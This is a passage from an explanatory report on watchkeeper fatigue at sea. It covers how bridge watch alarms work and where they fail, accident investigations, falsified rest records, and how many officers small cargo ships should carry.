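MAIB thought that another person on Scot Carrier's bridge would probably have deterred the second officer from using his tablet, and could have warned him that he was turning towards the barge. Kairit's chief officer fell asleep only after he had sent his lookout away. But company can also distract a watchkeeper, as it did on BBC Marmara, where the visitors brought beer. The second person needs to be assigned to keep a lookout and be willing to speak up.

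The evidence for active tasks is mixed too. Horizon's officers stayed awake on a morning watch that included cargo work, but that does not show that busy officers notice more. On Commodore Goodwill, the arrival checks took up the attention of both people on the bridge. In 2004 the cargo ship Scot Explorer hit a fishing vessel while its master was alone and busy at the chart table. Work that makes the officer look at other ships, such as taking repeated compass bearings of them, seems more promising than work that just fills the time.

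Good written procedures did not prevent the Scot Carrier collision. The fleet's manager, Intrada, had revised its procedures and training after two collisions and a buoy strike between 2004 and 2008, all with one person on the bridge. By 2021 its rules banned phones and similar devices on watch and required a lookout in the dark. The second officer had consistently good appraisals, and an outside audit less than three months before the collision had found no breaches of the safety code.

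Intrada's Scot Explorer later collided with the gas carrier Happy Falcon. According to MAIB's *Collision between general cargo vessel Scot Explorer and gas carrier Happy Falcon*, Moll wrote to the company about the standard of watchkeeping on board and again recommended, as he had after the Scot Carrier accident, that outside auditors examine navigation on every ship in the fleet. The company's own audits had found nothing wrong with navigation on Scot Carrier, where working without a lookout at night was normal.

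## How does a bridge watch alarm work, and does it prevent accidents?

A bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS), or watch alarm, is a countdown timer that restarts when the officer takes certain actions. If it runs out, an alarm sounds on the bridge and then, unless somebody responds, in the cabins of people who could take over. The sequence is the same whether the officer has fallen asleep, collapsed or left the bridge.

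### From the last reset to the master's cabin

The sequence comes from IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), also known as resolution MSC.128(75):

1. For 3 to 12 minutes after a reset, nothing happens. This is the dormant period.
2. A light flashes on the bridge, in a colour that does not impair night vision.
3. After 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge. It should alert the officer without startling.
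4. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds in the cabin of the master or a back-up officer, loud enough to wake a sleeping person.
5. After another 90 seconds, an alarm sounds for other crew members who could take action.

On larger ships, the last interval can last up to three minutes, to give the master or back-up officer time to reach the bridge. Ships that do not carry passengers may instead sound all the cabin alarms at once and leave out the last step. Only the master should be able to change the dormant period or switch the system off.

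Between the last reset and the cabin alarm, a ship covers

distance = speed × (dormant period + 0.5 minutes) ÷ 60,

with speed in knots and distance in nautical miles. The table gives the results for Danio's speed of 8 knots and NCL Salten's of 16, using the standard 90 seconds for the last interval.

| Speed | Dormant period | Distance to bridge alarm | Distance to cabin alarm | Distance to wider alarm |
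|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 knots | 3 minutes | 0.4 miles | 0.5 miles | 0.7 miles |
| 8 knots | 12 minutes | 1.6 miles | 1.7 miles | 1.9 miles |
| 16 knots | 3 minutes | 0.9 miles | 0.9 miles | 1.3 miles |
| 16 knots | 12 minutes | 3.3 miles | 3.3 miles | 3.7 miles |

The master then has to wake up, get to the bridge and work out what is wrong. If that takes three minutes, a ship at 16 knots covers another 0.8 miles.

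These distances matter most when a missed turn leaves the ship heading straight for land. They would have mattered little on Danio, which took hours to reach the rocks. In narrow waters, the alarm's time setting can determine whether the ship has an accident. The master of a 299-ton Japanese tanker dozed off at night just before a planned turn, and the ship hit a reef before the alarm's seven-minute interval was up. The alarm was later set to three minutes, according to JTSB's *Digest of Marine Accident Analyses* (2023).

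The Japan Transport Safety Board recommends setting the alarm to the shortest possible interval, though this interrupts the officer more often. An officer who resets the alarm only by pressing a button each time the light flashes presses it about 30 times in a six-hour watch at a 12-minute interval, and about 120 times at a three-minute interval.

The countdown starts at the last reset, not when the officer falls asleep, so the distances in the table are maximums. If an officer waits for the light before resetting the alarm, and is equally likely to nod off at any point in the countdown, half the dormant period is left on average when the officer falls asleep. With a motion sensor, nearly all of it is left, because every movement restarts the countdown.

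The alarm cannot be relied on to catch a sleep of about 70 seconds, like the one on the ferry Alfred, at any permitted setting. Even at the three-minute setting, it could interrupt so short a sleep only if more than two minutes of the countdown happened to have passed already.

### Buttons, bridge equipment and motion sensors

A bridge watch alarm detects actions by the officer, who can do all of them without looking out of the window. IMO's standard nevertheless describes a system that "monitors the awareness" of the officer.

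The simplest way to reset the alarm is to press a button, which silences it and starts a new dormant period. Holding the button down has no further effect, so nobody can defeat the system by wedging it down. The buttons must be in places with a proper view outside, which stops an officer from resetting the alarm from a cabin. But an officer can still press a button out of habit, or return to the bridge just to press it.

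MAIB's *Grounding and subsequent loss of the fishing vessel Ocean Maid* (2024) describes a lone watchkeeper who kept going down to the galley to make tea for the crew, as the job required, while the vessel approached Fraserburgh, Scotland, in October 2022. The alarm had a three-minute dormant period and would sound in the galley and cabins 30 seconds after the first warning in the wheelhouse.

At about 0539 the watchkeeper returned to the wheelhouse and reset the alarm, which had just started to sound. The vessel then changed course four times, but the watchkeeper could not later remember any of the changes. At about 0545 the watchkeeper went back to the tea, and at 0549 the vessel ran aground at 8 knots. All four people aboard escaped, but the vessel broke up. If the last reset was at 0545, the alarm would next have sounded in the galley at about 0548:30, half a minute before the grounding.

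Some alarms also reset when the officer uses other equipment. *How BNWAS Can Save Lives* (2021), an article by the manufacturer Furuno, gives changing the radar settings and checking the chart as examples, so an officer who is busy navigating will seldom hear the alarm. But an officer can use the equipment without keeping a lookout. Scot Carrier's second officer made his planned turns between video chats, and on a system connected to the autopilot, each turn would have restarted the countdown.

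Motion sensors require the least effort, but people also move in their sleep. JTSB describes a 498-ton cargo ship whose master dozed off in his chair one March morning. The sensor pointed lower than the manufacturer recommended and probably picked up the movements of his body and legs, so the alarm did not sound. The whistle of a 9,589-ton cargo ship woke him, but too late to stop his ship from hitting it. JTSB thought he had been less alert partly because he trusted the alarm to go off if he dozed.

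The manufacturer recommended placing the sensor so high that only a raised hand would stop the alarm. This makes it much harder for a sleeping person to trigger the sensor, but it also means the officer has to act deliberately, as with a button, though without touching anything.

In its 2023 flyer on navigational safeguards, MAIB lists the continued use of stand-alone alarms, which the officer has to reset by hand, among the factors common to the accidents it has investigated. It contrasts them with systems that reset when the officer uses bridge equipment or triggers a movement sensor. Crews may well find these systems less annoying and be more willing to leave them on. But the Japanese cases show the risk that such an alarm may also stay silent when the officer is asleep. IMO's standard specifies inputs that register "physical activity and mental alertness", and a badly aimed motion sensor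 registers only physical activity.

### From optional equipment to a legal requirement

Some vessels had watch alarms long before any international rule required them. In September 2002 the fishing vessel Jacoba ran aground while its only watchkeeper was asleep in the wheelhouse chair. It was the latest of several such groundings. MAIB's *The grounding of the fishing vessel Jacoba* (2002) reports that many of these vessels had alarms that failed to wake the watchkeeper and could not alert the rest of the crew.

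IMO had adopted its standard four months earlier, and it included cabin alarms, which address this weakness. gCaptain's *Shen Neng 1 oil spill*, an opinion piece, credits Denmark with proposing the system. But the standard recommended how alarms installed from July 2003 should work without requiring ships to carry one.

The obligation came in June 2009, when IMO amended SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, to cover passenger ships and all other ships of 150 gross tons or more. JTSB's *居眠りによる船舶事故防止に関する意見について* (2011), a notice on preventing accidents caused by dozing, sets out the timetable for ships on international voyages:

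- new ships: from 1 July 2011;
- existing passenger ships, and other existing ships of 3,000 tons or more: by the first survey after 1 July 2012;
- existing ships of 500 to 3,000 tons: by the first survey after 1 July 2013;
- existing ships of 150 to 500 tons: by the first survey after 1 July 2014.

Danio, at 1,499 tons, therefore had its alarm about a year before the rules required one. Flag states may also exempt alarms installed before July 2011 from full compliance with IMO's standard, according to Cult of Sea, a website for seafarers.

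Under SOLAS, each state decides how far to apply the rule to small domestic ships and fishing vessels. In May 2010, the JTSB urged Japan's transport minister to consider including them, because about 96% of dozing accidents involved vessels under 500 tons. Japan included them a year later and made masters responsible for keeping the alarm on throughout a voyage.

The new SOLAS rule conflicted with the 2002 standard on when the alarm must run. The 2002 standard says the alarm should run whenever the autopilot is engaged, and it includes an automatic mode that switches the alarm on and off with the autopilot. SOLAS now requires the alarm to run whenever the ship is under way at sea, even when somebody is steering by hand. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2010), the technical standard manufacturers use to build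 and test these alarms, noted that the automatic mode was unsuitable for ships under the new rule. In 2014 IMO advised ships not to use the mode until it had revised the 2002 standard, as Lloyd's Register told shipowners.

That revision does not seem to have happened. A draft new edition of the technical standard, IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), still incorporates the 2002 resolution. It also takes account of a later IMO resolution on bridge alert management, which coordinates the alerts from different equipment.

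Without the automatic mode, crews have to switch the alarm off in port, where the bridge is often empty and the alarm would soon wake people in their cabins. They then have to remember to switch it on again when they leave, which NCL Salten's captain said he forgot to do. In automatic mode, the alarm would not have depended on his memory. That mode does not cover hand steering, but an officer steering by hand has more to do and is probably less likely to fall asleep.

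### What happened on ships with the alarm on

Most of the European cargo ships described so far had their alarms off, but most of the ships in the Japanese accidents had theirs on. All 45 cargo ships and tankers in JTSB's digest had accidents because somebody dozed off. Of these, 40 had a watch alarm and 34 had it switched on, but it did not sound on 33 of those 34.

| Probable reason the alarm did not sound | Ships |
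|---|---|
| The sensor picked up the sleeping officer's movements | 16 |
| The accident happened before the set time was up | 9 |
| Either of these | 3 |
| Something was covering the sensor | 2 |
| Faulty wiring | 2 |
| Unknown | 1 |

Most of these failures look preventable. Four of the ships that may have had their accident before the alarm was due to sound had it set to more than ten minutes, and aiming a sensor higher costs nothing. Some ships may also have had simpler equipment than IMO's standard requires, since Japan recognises a second class of alarm with looser performance requirements and 39 of the 45 ships were under 500 tons.

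A failure rate of 33 out of 34 sounds damning, but the digest leaves out every ship whose alarm woke the officer in time. Suppose that the alarm sounds in a share *s* of the sleeps that would otherwise end in an accident, and that when it sounds it prevents the accident in a share *w* of cases. Among the accidents that still happen, the ratio of sounding to silent alarms is then

*s*(1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − *s*) = 1/33.

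The Japanese figures fit two possibilities equally well. If *s* is one half, *w* is about 97%, and the alarms prevent almost as many accidents as they miss. If *s* is only 3%, *w* is about zero, and the alarms prevent almost no accidents.

Of the ships in accidents that had an alarm, 85% had it on. To tell whether accidents are more or less frequent with the alarm on, we would also need to know the share of their hours at sea that such ships normally have it on. Nobody has measured this share, and counts of lone watchkeepers have the same exposure problem. If the share is 95%, the accident rate with the alarm on is about 0.3 times the rate with it off. If it is 70%, the rate with the alarm on is 2.4 times as high as with it off.

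An alarm can also sound and fail to wake anyone. *海難防止へのインフォメーション* (2024), from 海難審判・船舶事故調査協会, a Japanese association that publishes summaries of marine tribunal rulings, describes a 498-ton cargo ship carrying stone along the coast of Kochi Prefecture on the night of 8 March 2021. The master was alone on watch and short of sleep, partly because he also came to the bridge outside his own watches to direct course changes. He felt drowsy, washed his face and went back to leaning on the steering stand. He fell asleep, and the alarm, set to three minutes, sounded without waking him. The ship hit a breakwater and later had to be scrapped. It may be the only ship in JTSB's digest whose alarm went off.

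The tribunal held that he should have called another crew member to share the watch. His case and that of Kairit, whose chief officer slept through half an hour of ringing, suggest that a bridge alarm is not enough for a badly tired officer. The ship then depends on the cabin alarms, which help only if somebody hears them and gets to the bridge in time.

### Have the alarms reduced accidents?

There appears to be no sound estimate of how many accidents watch alarms have prevented, or of whether the 2009 rule reduced groundings. The existing data were collected for other purposes.

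Japan's baseline comes from accident reports published between January 2004 and March 2010, in which JTSB found that dozing caused about 10% of all ship accidents and 23% of groundings. Few of the vessels had an alarm at the time, and some that did had switched it off. The later digest isn't directly comparable because it covers only cargo ships and tankers, whereas fishing vessels were the largest group in the baseline. It also counts dozing accidents without comparing them with all accidents. It does show that dozing accidents continued after the rule took effect, averaging nine a year in reports published from 2018 to 2022, mostly on ships with an alarm.

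Total accident figures are even less informative about whether the alarms work. Japan's Cabinet Office reports in *海上交通*, a chapter on maritime safety, that 1,702 vessels were in accidents around Japan in 2025, down by a quarter from an average of 2,256 a year in fiscal 2011 to 2015. About 70% were pleasure boats, fishing vessels and other small craft. Ships were already fitting alarms during the earlier period, and the Cabinet Office credits the fall to a range of other measures, including AIS-based navigation support.

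Larger ships had to fit alarms first, so if alarms work, groundings with a sleeping officer should have fallen on ships over 3,000 tons a year or two before they fell on smaller ones. British numbers are too small to show this. MAIB's 12 fatigue groundings between 2004 and mid-2013 come to little more than one a year, so even a halving of the rate would be hard to distinguish from chance. A larger international data set might work, although many ships had to adopt ECDIS over much the same period, which could also have reduced groundings.

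A study would also need to know which alarms were on, but the records are poor. MAIB found that voyage data recorders often did not record the alarm's status. Logbooks may also be wrong. Nautilus Federation's *Containership's bridge deserted for an hour after officer disappears* describes a ship where nobody was in charge on the bridge for an hour and the alarm was off, though every watchkeeper had logged it as active. In Professional Mariner's *Rise of BNWAS adds to concerns over alarm fatigue*, a safety director for US towing companies said the industry was unlikely to have much data on how crews used the alarms.

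Above all, the alarm's successes are almost never recorded, because an officer woken by it in open water has good reason not to mention it. Even a colleague who notices a lapse may not report it. CHIRP, a confidential reporting scheme, received a report of an officer who was badly fatigued on watches without a lookout, and asked why nobody had told the master.

Kairit's near miss came to light because traffic services in two countries noticed it. The ship's bridge watch alarm was off. If it had been on, even at its longest setting, it would have sounded in the master's cabin before 0600, more than 50 minutes before he came up to the bridge, and MSIU would probably not have written its *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025).

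The remaining evidence comes from individual accidents, and it makes a fairly good case for the alarm because many officers slept far longer than any permitted alarm interval. Nautical Institute's *Fatigue wins again as ship hits seawall at 15 knots* describes an officer who felt drowsy, walked briskly round the bridge to wake himself up, and then sat down. He slept for 40 to 50 minutes until the impact threw him out of the chair. The ship had no watch alarm and was not legally required to have one. An alarm set to 12 minutes would have sounded in the master's cabin at least 27 minutes before the collision.

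Investigators who consider such cases usually think, with some caution, that an alarm would have helped. The skipper of Crystal Stream, the trawler lost in Loch Fyne in 2025, was probably severely fatigued, and his alarm was not operating. MAIB judged in its *Safety flyer to the fishing industry* (2026) that a working alarm "stood a good chance" of waking him, so that he could arrange for someone else to take over.

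Watch alarms that are switched on, correctly aimed and audible in the cabins therefore probably prevent a good share of the groundings that happen after an officer has slept for a long time. They help much less when the officer falls asleep briefly close to land, and hardly at all when the officer is awake but looking at something else.

### Detecting sleepiness directly

A watch alarm can respond only after the officer becomes inactive. A sensor that detected sleepiness could warn the officer earlier, perhaps before they fell asleep. Researchers have tried cameras that track the eyes, electrodes that record brain activity, and wearable sensors for breathing, heart rate and sweating.

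Research on fatigue monitoring for ships is still at an early stage. *Investigating an Integrated Sensor Fusion System for Mental Fatigue Assessment* proposes combining several sensors because a single one can be too imprecise to judge an operator's condition. It also notes that few studies have examined fatigue in ship simulators. In *EEG-Based Driver Fatigue Monitoring within a Human–Ship–Environment System*, Ren, Guan and colleagues (2023) recorded volunteers' brain activity and tired them with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. The mental fatigue this causes comes from concentrating, and it may look quite different from the sleepiness of an officer with nothing to do at 0400.

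The most relevant recent results come from railways, where drivers have long used a dead man's handle. Like a watch alarm, it requires them to keep showing that they can respond. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) found that drivers reported becoming sleepier over a session but did not miss more of the device's prompts, and their reaction times improved. Practised drivers can evidently keep responding while they get sleepier. If the same is true of ships' officers, regularly resetting the alarm is poor evidence that an officer is alert.

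In the same experiment, the length of the drivers' blinks, measured by eye tracking, did not change with fatigue. A belt that measured breathing gave the clearest signal of fatigue. The drivers also rated the belt more comfortable, at 4.2 out of 5 against 3.55 for eye tracking. These results are discouraging for systems that rely on blinks, but one measure in one study of train drivers does not rule out cameras on ships, which could also track head position or how long the eyes stay closed.

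False alarms would be a problem for any system that detects sleepiness. Suppose a detector checks the officer once a minute and wrongly reports sleepiness in 1% of checks. An officer who is wide awake would get, on average, between three and four false alarms in a six-hour watch. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about one every three watches. The detector would have to be that accurate in the dark, on a moving ship, and with officers who differ widely in how they show tiredness. No published trials on working ships appear to have tested whether a detector can do this or whether it prevents groundings.

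## Why are alarms switched off, lookouts sent away and rest records falsified?

Watch alarms, lookouts and rest records protect a ship only if the crew use them properly, and each has a different drawback. Leaving the alarm on takes no working time and is at worst annoying. Posting a lookout takes hours of a sailor's working time. An accurate rest record can delay the ship or prompt awkward questions from the company's office.

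### Watch alarms

In its 2023 flyer, MAIB reports that crews saw the watch alarm as an unnecessary nuisance. This is understandable on older bridges, where the alarm is often an added unit with its own reset button. An officer who stays awake may have to press the button dozens of times in a watch without ever seeing any benefit.

On Danio, nobody had told the officers to use the alarm even though it was a nuisance. The owners knew what it was for and had paid for a new one. But MAIB found that they had no written policy on using it, and the ship's safety management system (the company's written safety procedures) did not require its use. The owners relied on their senior officers to use it. Normally either the master or the chief officer of each ship was a long-serving employee, but on Danio both were new.

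On Danio, the key meant to give the master control of the alarm was left in the panel, and MAIB's flyer lists keys and codes kept on the bridge among the common factors. Removing the key stops a watchkeeper from switching the alarm off to get some quiet, but it doesn't help if the master leaves the alarm off, as the masters of Danio and Solong did. On NCL Salten, removing the key left the second officer unable to switch the alarm on. Recording the alarm's status on the voyage data recorder would be a better check on masters, because inspectors and auditors could see whether the alarm had been on during earlier voyages.

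Crews of large tankers disable alarms too. At about 0602 on 19 July 2024, the Singapore-registered tanker Hafnia Nile hit the anchored tanker Ceres I in the South China Sea at 14 knots. Hafnia Nile was carrying about 300,000 barrels of naphtha, a flammable oil product, to Japan. Both ships caught fire, and one person died.

Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau published its final report on a fatal 2024 collision in the South China Sea at the end of December 2025. Schuler (2026), in *Fatal South China Sea Collision*, describes a chain of failures including crew fatigue, disabled alarms and inadequate watchkeeping. The Maritime Executive's *Singapore Cites Fatigue, Manning and Safety Culture in Fatal 2024 Accident* (2026) adds crew size and safety culture. With so many failures at once, it is hard to say how much difference leaving the alarms on would have made by itself.

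### Lookouts

The sailor who should be on lookout at night is usually also needed for maintenance the next day. According to MAIB's flyer, some crews put this maintenance first, and some were at or near the legal minimum size and could not cover all the work on board. MAIB also found that crews did not fully understand what a lookout adds to the bridge team.

*A culture of adjustment* (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020) quotes a captain with only five crew members who said that he could not both maintain the ship and have a man on the bridge. He added that not recording a lookout would put the ship at risk in a port inspection. An accident investigator told the researchers that a lookout named in the logbook may actually be resting, because the ship cannot otherwise meet the rest rules.

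Danio's crew could have kept a lookout at night, but it would have taken up much of the two qualified seamen's working time. In mid-March, there are about 12 hours between sunset and sunrise. If the two men had split them equally, each would have stood lookout for 42 hours in a full week at sea. Under the legal maximum of 91 working hours, each would have had 49 hours left for other work. In December, when the night off northern England lasts about 17 hours, each would have had about 31.

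The ship had enough crew to post a lookout, but not enough to post one and still do the same amount of daytime work. Somebody had to choose between them, and the office can spot missed painting much more easily than a missing lookout at 0200.

### What the rest rules allow

Two international conventions limit working hours at sea. The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 (MLC), from the International Labour Organization, lets each flag state choose between two standards:

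- at most 14 hours of work in any 24 hours and 72 in any seven days; or
- at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 in any seven days.

STCW sets minimum hours of rest but allows exceptions that reduce weekly rest to 70 hours for up to two weeks at a time. An older labour convention set the same limits when the Danio grounded, and they still apply.

One standard requires at least 77 hours of rest a week, which leaves up to 91 hours for work. The other limits work to 72 hours a week, 19 fewer. Watches of six hours on and six off (6/6) add up to 84 hours a week, which is within the first limit but over the second.

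| Standard | Most work allowed per week | 6/6 watches alone | Hours left for other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work limit | 72 hours | 84 hours | None (12 hours over) |
| Rest limit | 91 hours | 84 hours | 7 |
| Rest limit with the temporary exception | 98 hours | 84 hours | 14 |

A ship on continuous 6/6 watches would therefore break the law under the first standard even if its watchkeepers did no cargo work. *Quantifying an inconvenient truth* (Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports that most flag states choose the rest standard, which makes the schedule legal on paper, with seven hours a week to spare.

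The daily rule is even tighter. An officer may split the ten hours of rest into at most two periods, one of which must last at least six hours. Under 6/6, both rest periods are exactly six hours long, so the officer can do up to two hours of extra work a day, but only if it all comes out of the same period. An hour-long drill in the middle of a rest period breaks the rule because it splits the day's rest into three. Working 15 minutes late after both watches also breaks it, because neither rest period then lasts six hours.

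MAIB doubted that anyone could get six continuous hours of rest on a 6/6 schedule, since eating, washing and falling asleep take time. But legally, rest is any time outside working hours, including time spent eating and washing. The schedule can therefore comply with the rule, as long as every handover is on time and the officer has no other work.

Some companies get round the six-hour rule by switching to seven hours on and five off, then five on and seven off. The officer still works 84 hours a week, but one rest period is an hour longer than the law requires. A participant in the study by Baumler and colleagues refused to adopt this pattern because it would only hide the real problem. Kairit used the pattern, and its chief officer fell asleep on watch although his recorded rest was legal.

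Helen Sampson, who directs a seafarers' research centre at Cardiff University, argues that crews can lack rest even when ships follow the Maritime Labour Convention. In the university's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care*, she says an overhaul of the rules is "long overdue" and notes that NCL Salten had visited three ports in the 24 hours before it ran aground.

### Danio's spreadsheet

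Danio's officers entered their hours afterwards in a spreadsheet that turned a cell red if the hours broke a limit. The crew then changed the hours until the red disappeared and copied the result into a second report, which they signed, filed and sent to the office.

The chief officer worked 17 hours on 14 March 2013, two days before the grounding. In the official record, his five hours of cargo work became two, from 1900 to 2100, which brought his total for the day down to 14 hours, the legal maximum.

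False entries did not always hide long hours. The master's record showed him keeping sea watches while the ship was in Perth, but he had worked by day. He may have just filled in the usual pattern. Whatever the reason, the records would have misled anyone using them to decide whether the officers needed a night in port.

The spreadsheet also shows how much work the rules allow. Its entries for the chief officer add up to 88 hours of work in the first seven days of March, and it marked each day as acceptable. The entries may not be accurate, but if they are, he was within the rest limit despite working 16 hours more than the alternative work limit.

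Other ships use commercial software in much the same way. An officer told Baumler and colleagues that he disliked seeing any red in his record and adjusted it to avoid trouble. An accident investigator described programs that would not save an entry until it complied with the rest rules. Other programs mark altered entries in blue, but an inspector can't tell from the colour whether the officer was correcting a mistake or hiding a breach.

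### How many seafarers alter their records?

Researchers at the World Maritime University in Malmö, Sweden, have studied the falsification of rest records twice. The Seafarers' Trust, a charity set up by the international transport workers' union, funded both studies. In the first, Baumler and colleagues held 71 interviews with 81 people, including 20 seafarers and 21 port inspectors from 16 countries. A serving ship's captain interviewed the seafarers, to gain their trust, and asked about "adjustment" because words such as "forging" might have put them off.

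All 20 seafarers had altered records or seen others do it. Seventeen blamed crews that were too small, especially in port and on 6/6 watches, and 11 thought altering records had become part of the culture of shipping. A second officer said he planned the next voyage after a six-hour cargo watch and recorded the time as rest, because logging it as work would show a violation.

Twenty interviews can explain why seafarers alter records, but they can't show how many do it. *Ship first*, a journal article on the same question, also rests on 20 interviews, apparently the same ones, so it adds little independent evidence.

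The second study was much larger. Bhatia and colleagues ran an online survey in six languages from June to December 2022 and analysed 6,304 responses from seafarers of 113 nationalities. On the main questions about records:

- 88.3% said they exceeded the limits at least once a month, and 16.5% did so more than ten times;
- 64.3% said they sometimes altered the record when they exceeded the limits, and 31.6% said they did not;
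- most of the remaining 4.1% said that somebody else, such as a superior, altered it for them.

The share who alter records is higher among those who exceed the limits. If nobody who stayed within the limits altered a record, that share is about 73% (64.3 ÷ 88.3).

The respondents were volunteers, and seafarers unhappy with their hours may have been more likely to answer. Others may have been reluctant to admit to falsifying documents, even anonymously. The survey also covered engineers and crews of large ships, so it does not give a figure for lone watchkeepers on coasters. Still, earlier surveys gave similar results. In a mid-2000s survey of British seafarers, 37.3% said they never under-recorded their hours, and in a 2016 survey of 340 junior deck officers from Latvia, 31% said they recorded all their overtime and never broke the rest rules.

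Most respondents agreed that people altered records to avoid findings at inspections (80.2%) and to avoid problems with the company (75.0%), while 31.1% agreed that people did it for money. Some companies pay masters a bonus for a clean record.

The survey also asked what happened when a ship reported a breach to its company. Two-thirds of respondents said the company questioned how the ship was run, and 49.1% said it told them to change the record. Only 22.4% said it sent extra crew.

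### Why inspectors and auditors pass the ships

Inspectors from the port state, the country whose port a ship is visiting, can detain the ship if they find serious breaches. Baumler and colleagues found that, to check working hours, inspectors routinely looked only at the posted watch schedule and the rest records. To go further, an inspector needs "clear grounds", meaning evidence that something is wrong, which well-falsified records don't provide.

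Inspectors also have little time. One described days with three ships to visit, at two to three hours each. Inspectors must also avoid delaying a ship without good reason, and some worried about complaints or claims for damages if they detained a ship on weak evidence. Nine of the 11 inspectors polled said that violations and altered records were not easy to detect.

The other two, both former senior ship's officers, thought it was easy with the right methods. One recommended comparing the records with other documents and then interviewing the crew. A captain told the researchers that his deck log and his rest records were "totally different", but that inspectors did not compare them. Some ships also keep a separate, accurate overtime sheet for paying the crew.

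In April 2009, four years before Danio grounded, port inspectors at Blyth, in north-east England, recorded that its crew had falsified their hours. According to MAIB, the owners did very little about it. After the grounding, inspectors at the same port had every reason to examine the damaged ship closely. They listed 15 deficiencies, including lone watches at night and the unused alarm, and detained the ship.

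Port states also run inspection campaigns on a single subject. From September to November 2014, a campaign under the Paris agreement on port inspections checked whether ships kept accurate rest records and posted lookouts. The MCA led the task force for it. Any count of false records from such a campaign is a minimum, because a carefully altered record looks just like an honest one.

Six years later, Baumler and colleagues still recommended campaigns focused on accuracy, with inspectors trained beforehand in cross-checking. They also proposed that a two-watch schedule alone should be enough to justify a detailed inspection.

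Company auditors have more time and fewer legal constraints, but they passed Danio too. An outside audit in December 2010 and a follow-up in May 2011 recorded nothing wrong. On 21 February 2013, less than a month before the grounding, the owner's representative found no deficiencies and reported that the crew understood the safety management system and that it was in use at all levels.

That audit could easily have found the missing lookouts. The bridge notice named two people as lookouts, but their rest records showed that they had never done the job. MAIB wrote that even a cursory look at the records would have revealed this. The owners almost certainly knew already, in which case the main problem was that they were willing to accept it.

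Even an auditor with no such conflict of interest usually visits a ship in port, where nobody is keeping a sea watch. The auditor therefore has to rely on paperwork, and crews prepare it knowing this. An investigator told Baumler and colleagues about a crew that had ticked the sextant on a bridge checklist although the ship had no sextant.

According to Bhatia and colleagues, MAIB found that Priscilla's crew had falsified records to convince auditors that the ship kept a second person on lookout at night. The crew of BBC Marmara systematically falsified their records to satisfy audits and inspections. An audit that checks only whether the paperwork is complete will pass such ships more easily than a ship whose crew honestly record their breaches.

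After the Danio grounding, MAIB recommended that the owner's auditors check what crews actually did. The owner audited the ship again and sent its masters a circular requiring them to post lookouts during darkness and use the alarm.

### Are the officers to blame, or the size of the crew?

On one view, officers who switch off alarms and sign false records know they are breaking the rules, and prosecuting them will deter others. Courts and prosecutors have often acted on this view, as they did with NCL Salten's captain. Singapore charged two of Hafnia Nile's crew, including the officer in charge of the watch (Schuler, 2025, *Two Crew Members Charged in Fatal Singapore Tanker Collision*). Some shipowners hold a similar view, and one company's representative told Baumler and colleagues that the company treated altered records as almost criminal.

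Baumler and colleagues consider crews that are too small the root cause of both the breaches and the false records. If the work does not fit into the legal hours, any officer on that ship will break the rules, and punishing one officer will not stop the next from doing the same.

The Danio case supports the second view on rest records. Inspectors found false records in 2009 and investigators found them again in 2013, when both senior officers were on their first contract with the company, so different people had falsified records in the same jobs. But the ship had the same owner both times, so the case doesn't show how much was due to the small crew and how much to a company that tolerated false records. The division of work on board also mattered, since the master left all the cargo work to the chief officer.

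Crew size does not explain why officers leave the alarm off. Switching it on would have taken none of the Danio officers' working time, and they needed it more than a larger crew would. BBC Marmara had more crew than its certificate required, yet it sailed with its alarm off and no lookout, and its crew falsified the records. A larger crew would probably reduce the pressure to falsify rest records, but it would not by itself make people use the alarm or post a lookout.

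The threat of prosecution is unlikely to outweigh the pressure that seafarers face from their companies. Prosecutions usually follow accidents, which are rare, while a red cell in a rest record can bring an email from the office the same week. Seafarers in the 2020 study feared their company more than the authorities, and many worked on short contracts that the company might not renew. Prosecution makes more sense for the alarm, which a master can switch on, than for a rest record that would be honest only if the ship stayed in port. Prosecution would also put more pressure on companies if courts punished them along with the master, as a British court did in the lookout case that UK P&I Club described.

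In the Hafnia Nile case, Singapore's prosecutors charged individuals, while its safety investigators also pointed to the size of the crew and the safety culture. These responses are compatible, because an officer can be at fault on a ship that has too few crew.

False records also make it harder to tell whether crews are too small. A shipping company told Baumler and colleagues that crews would get extra members only if they recorded their true hours, because otherwise nothing proved they were short-handed. Bhatia and colleagues note that US investigators of the Exxon Valdez oil spill found in 1990 that overtime reports had been manipulated to support requests about crew size. If a flag state relies on such records, a ship with two watchkeepers will appear to meet the rest rules, and the state will have little reason to require a third.

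## How many watchkeeping officers should a ship carry?

International law does not fix the number of officers on a merchant ship. The SOLAS treaty requires each flag state to ensure that its ships have sufficient and efficient crews, and leaves the state to decide what that means. Small coastal cargo ships often carry two watchkeepers, the master and a chief officer. MAIB and the seafarers' unions have argued for about twenty years that they should carry three.

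### How a flag state sets the minimum

The company that runs a ship proposes a crew, and the flag state checks the proposal and issues the minimum safe manning certificate. IMO's *Principles of minimum safe manning* (resolution A.1047(27), 2011) is a non-binding recommendation on how the state should do this. It asks governments to observe its general principles and procedure, but only to "take into account" its guidelines on working out crew numbers.

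Under those guidelines, the state should consider how many people the ship needs at peak workload, taking into account hours of duty and rest. *A Rough Guide to interpreting the Principles of Safe Manning*, by Lloyd and Squire, gives mooring in bad weather as an example of a peak. The Luxembourg Maritime Administration's *Minimum Safe Manning Document* is similarly broad and calls for a crew large enough for navigation, security and routine maintenance in all reasonably foreseeable conditions, and for emergencies.

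A ship with two watchkeeping officers has very little margin under such a test. On 6/6 watches, each officer has at most seven hours a week for other work, compared with 35 for each of three officers on 4/8 watches.

The UK turned the general principles into a table, which MAIB reproduced in its Danio report. These are the total numbers of deck officers, including the master:

| Gross tonnage | Unlimited trading | Near-coastal trading |
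|---|---|---|
| 3,000 or more | 4 | 3 |
| 500 to 3,000 | 3 | 3, or 2 if the master keeps watches |
| Under 500 | 3, or 2 if the master keeps watches | 2 |

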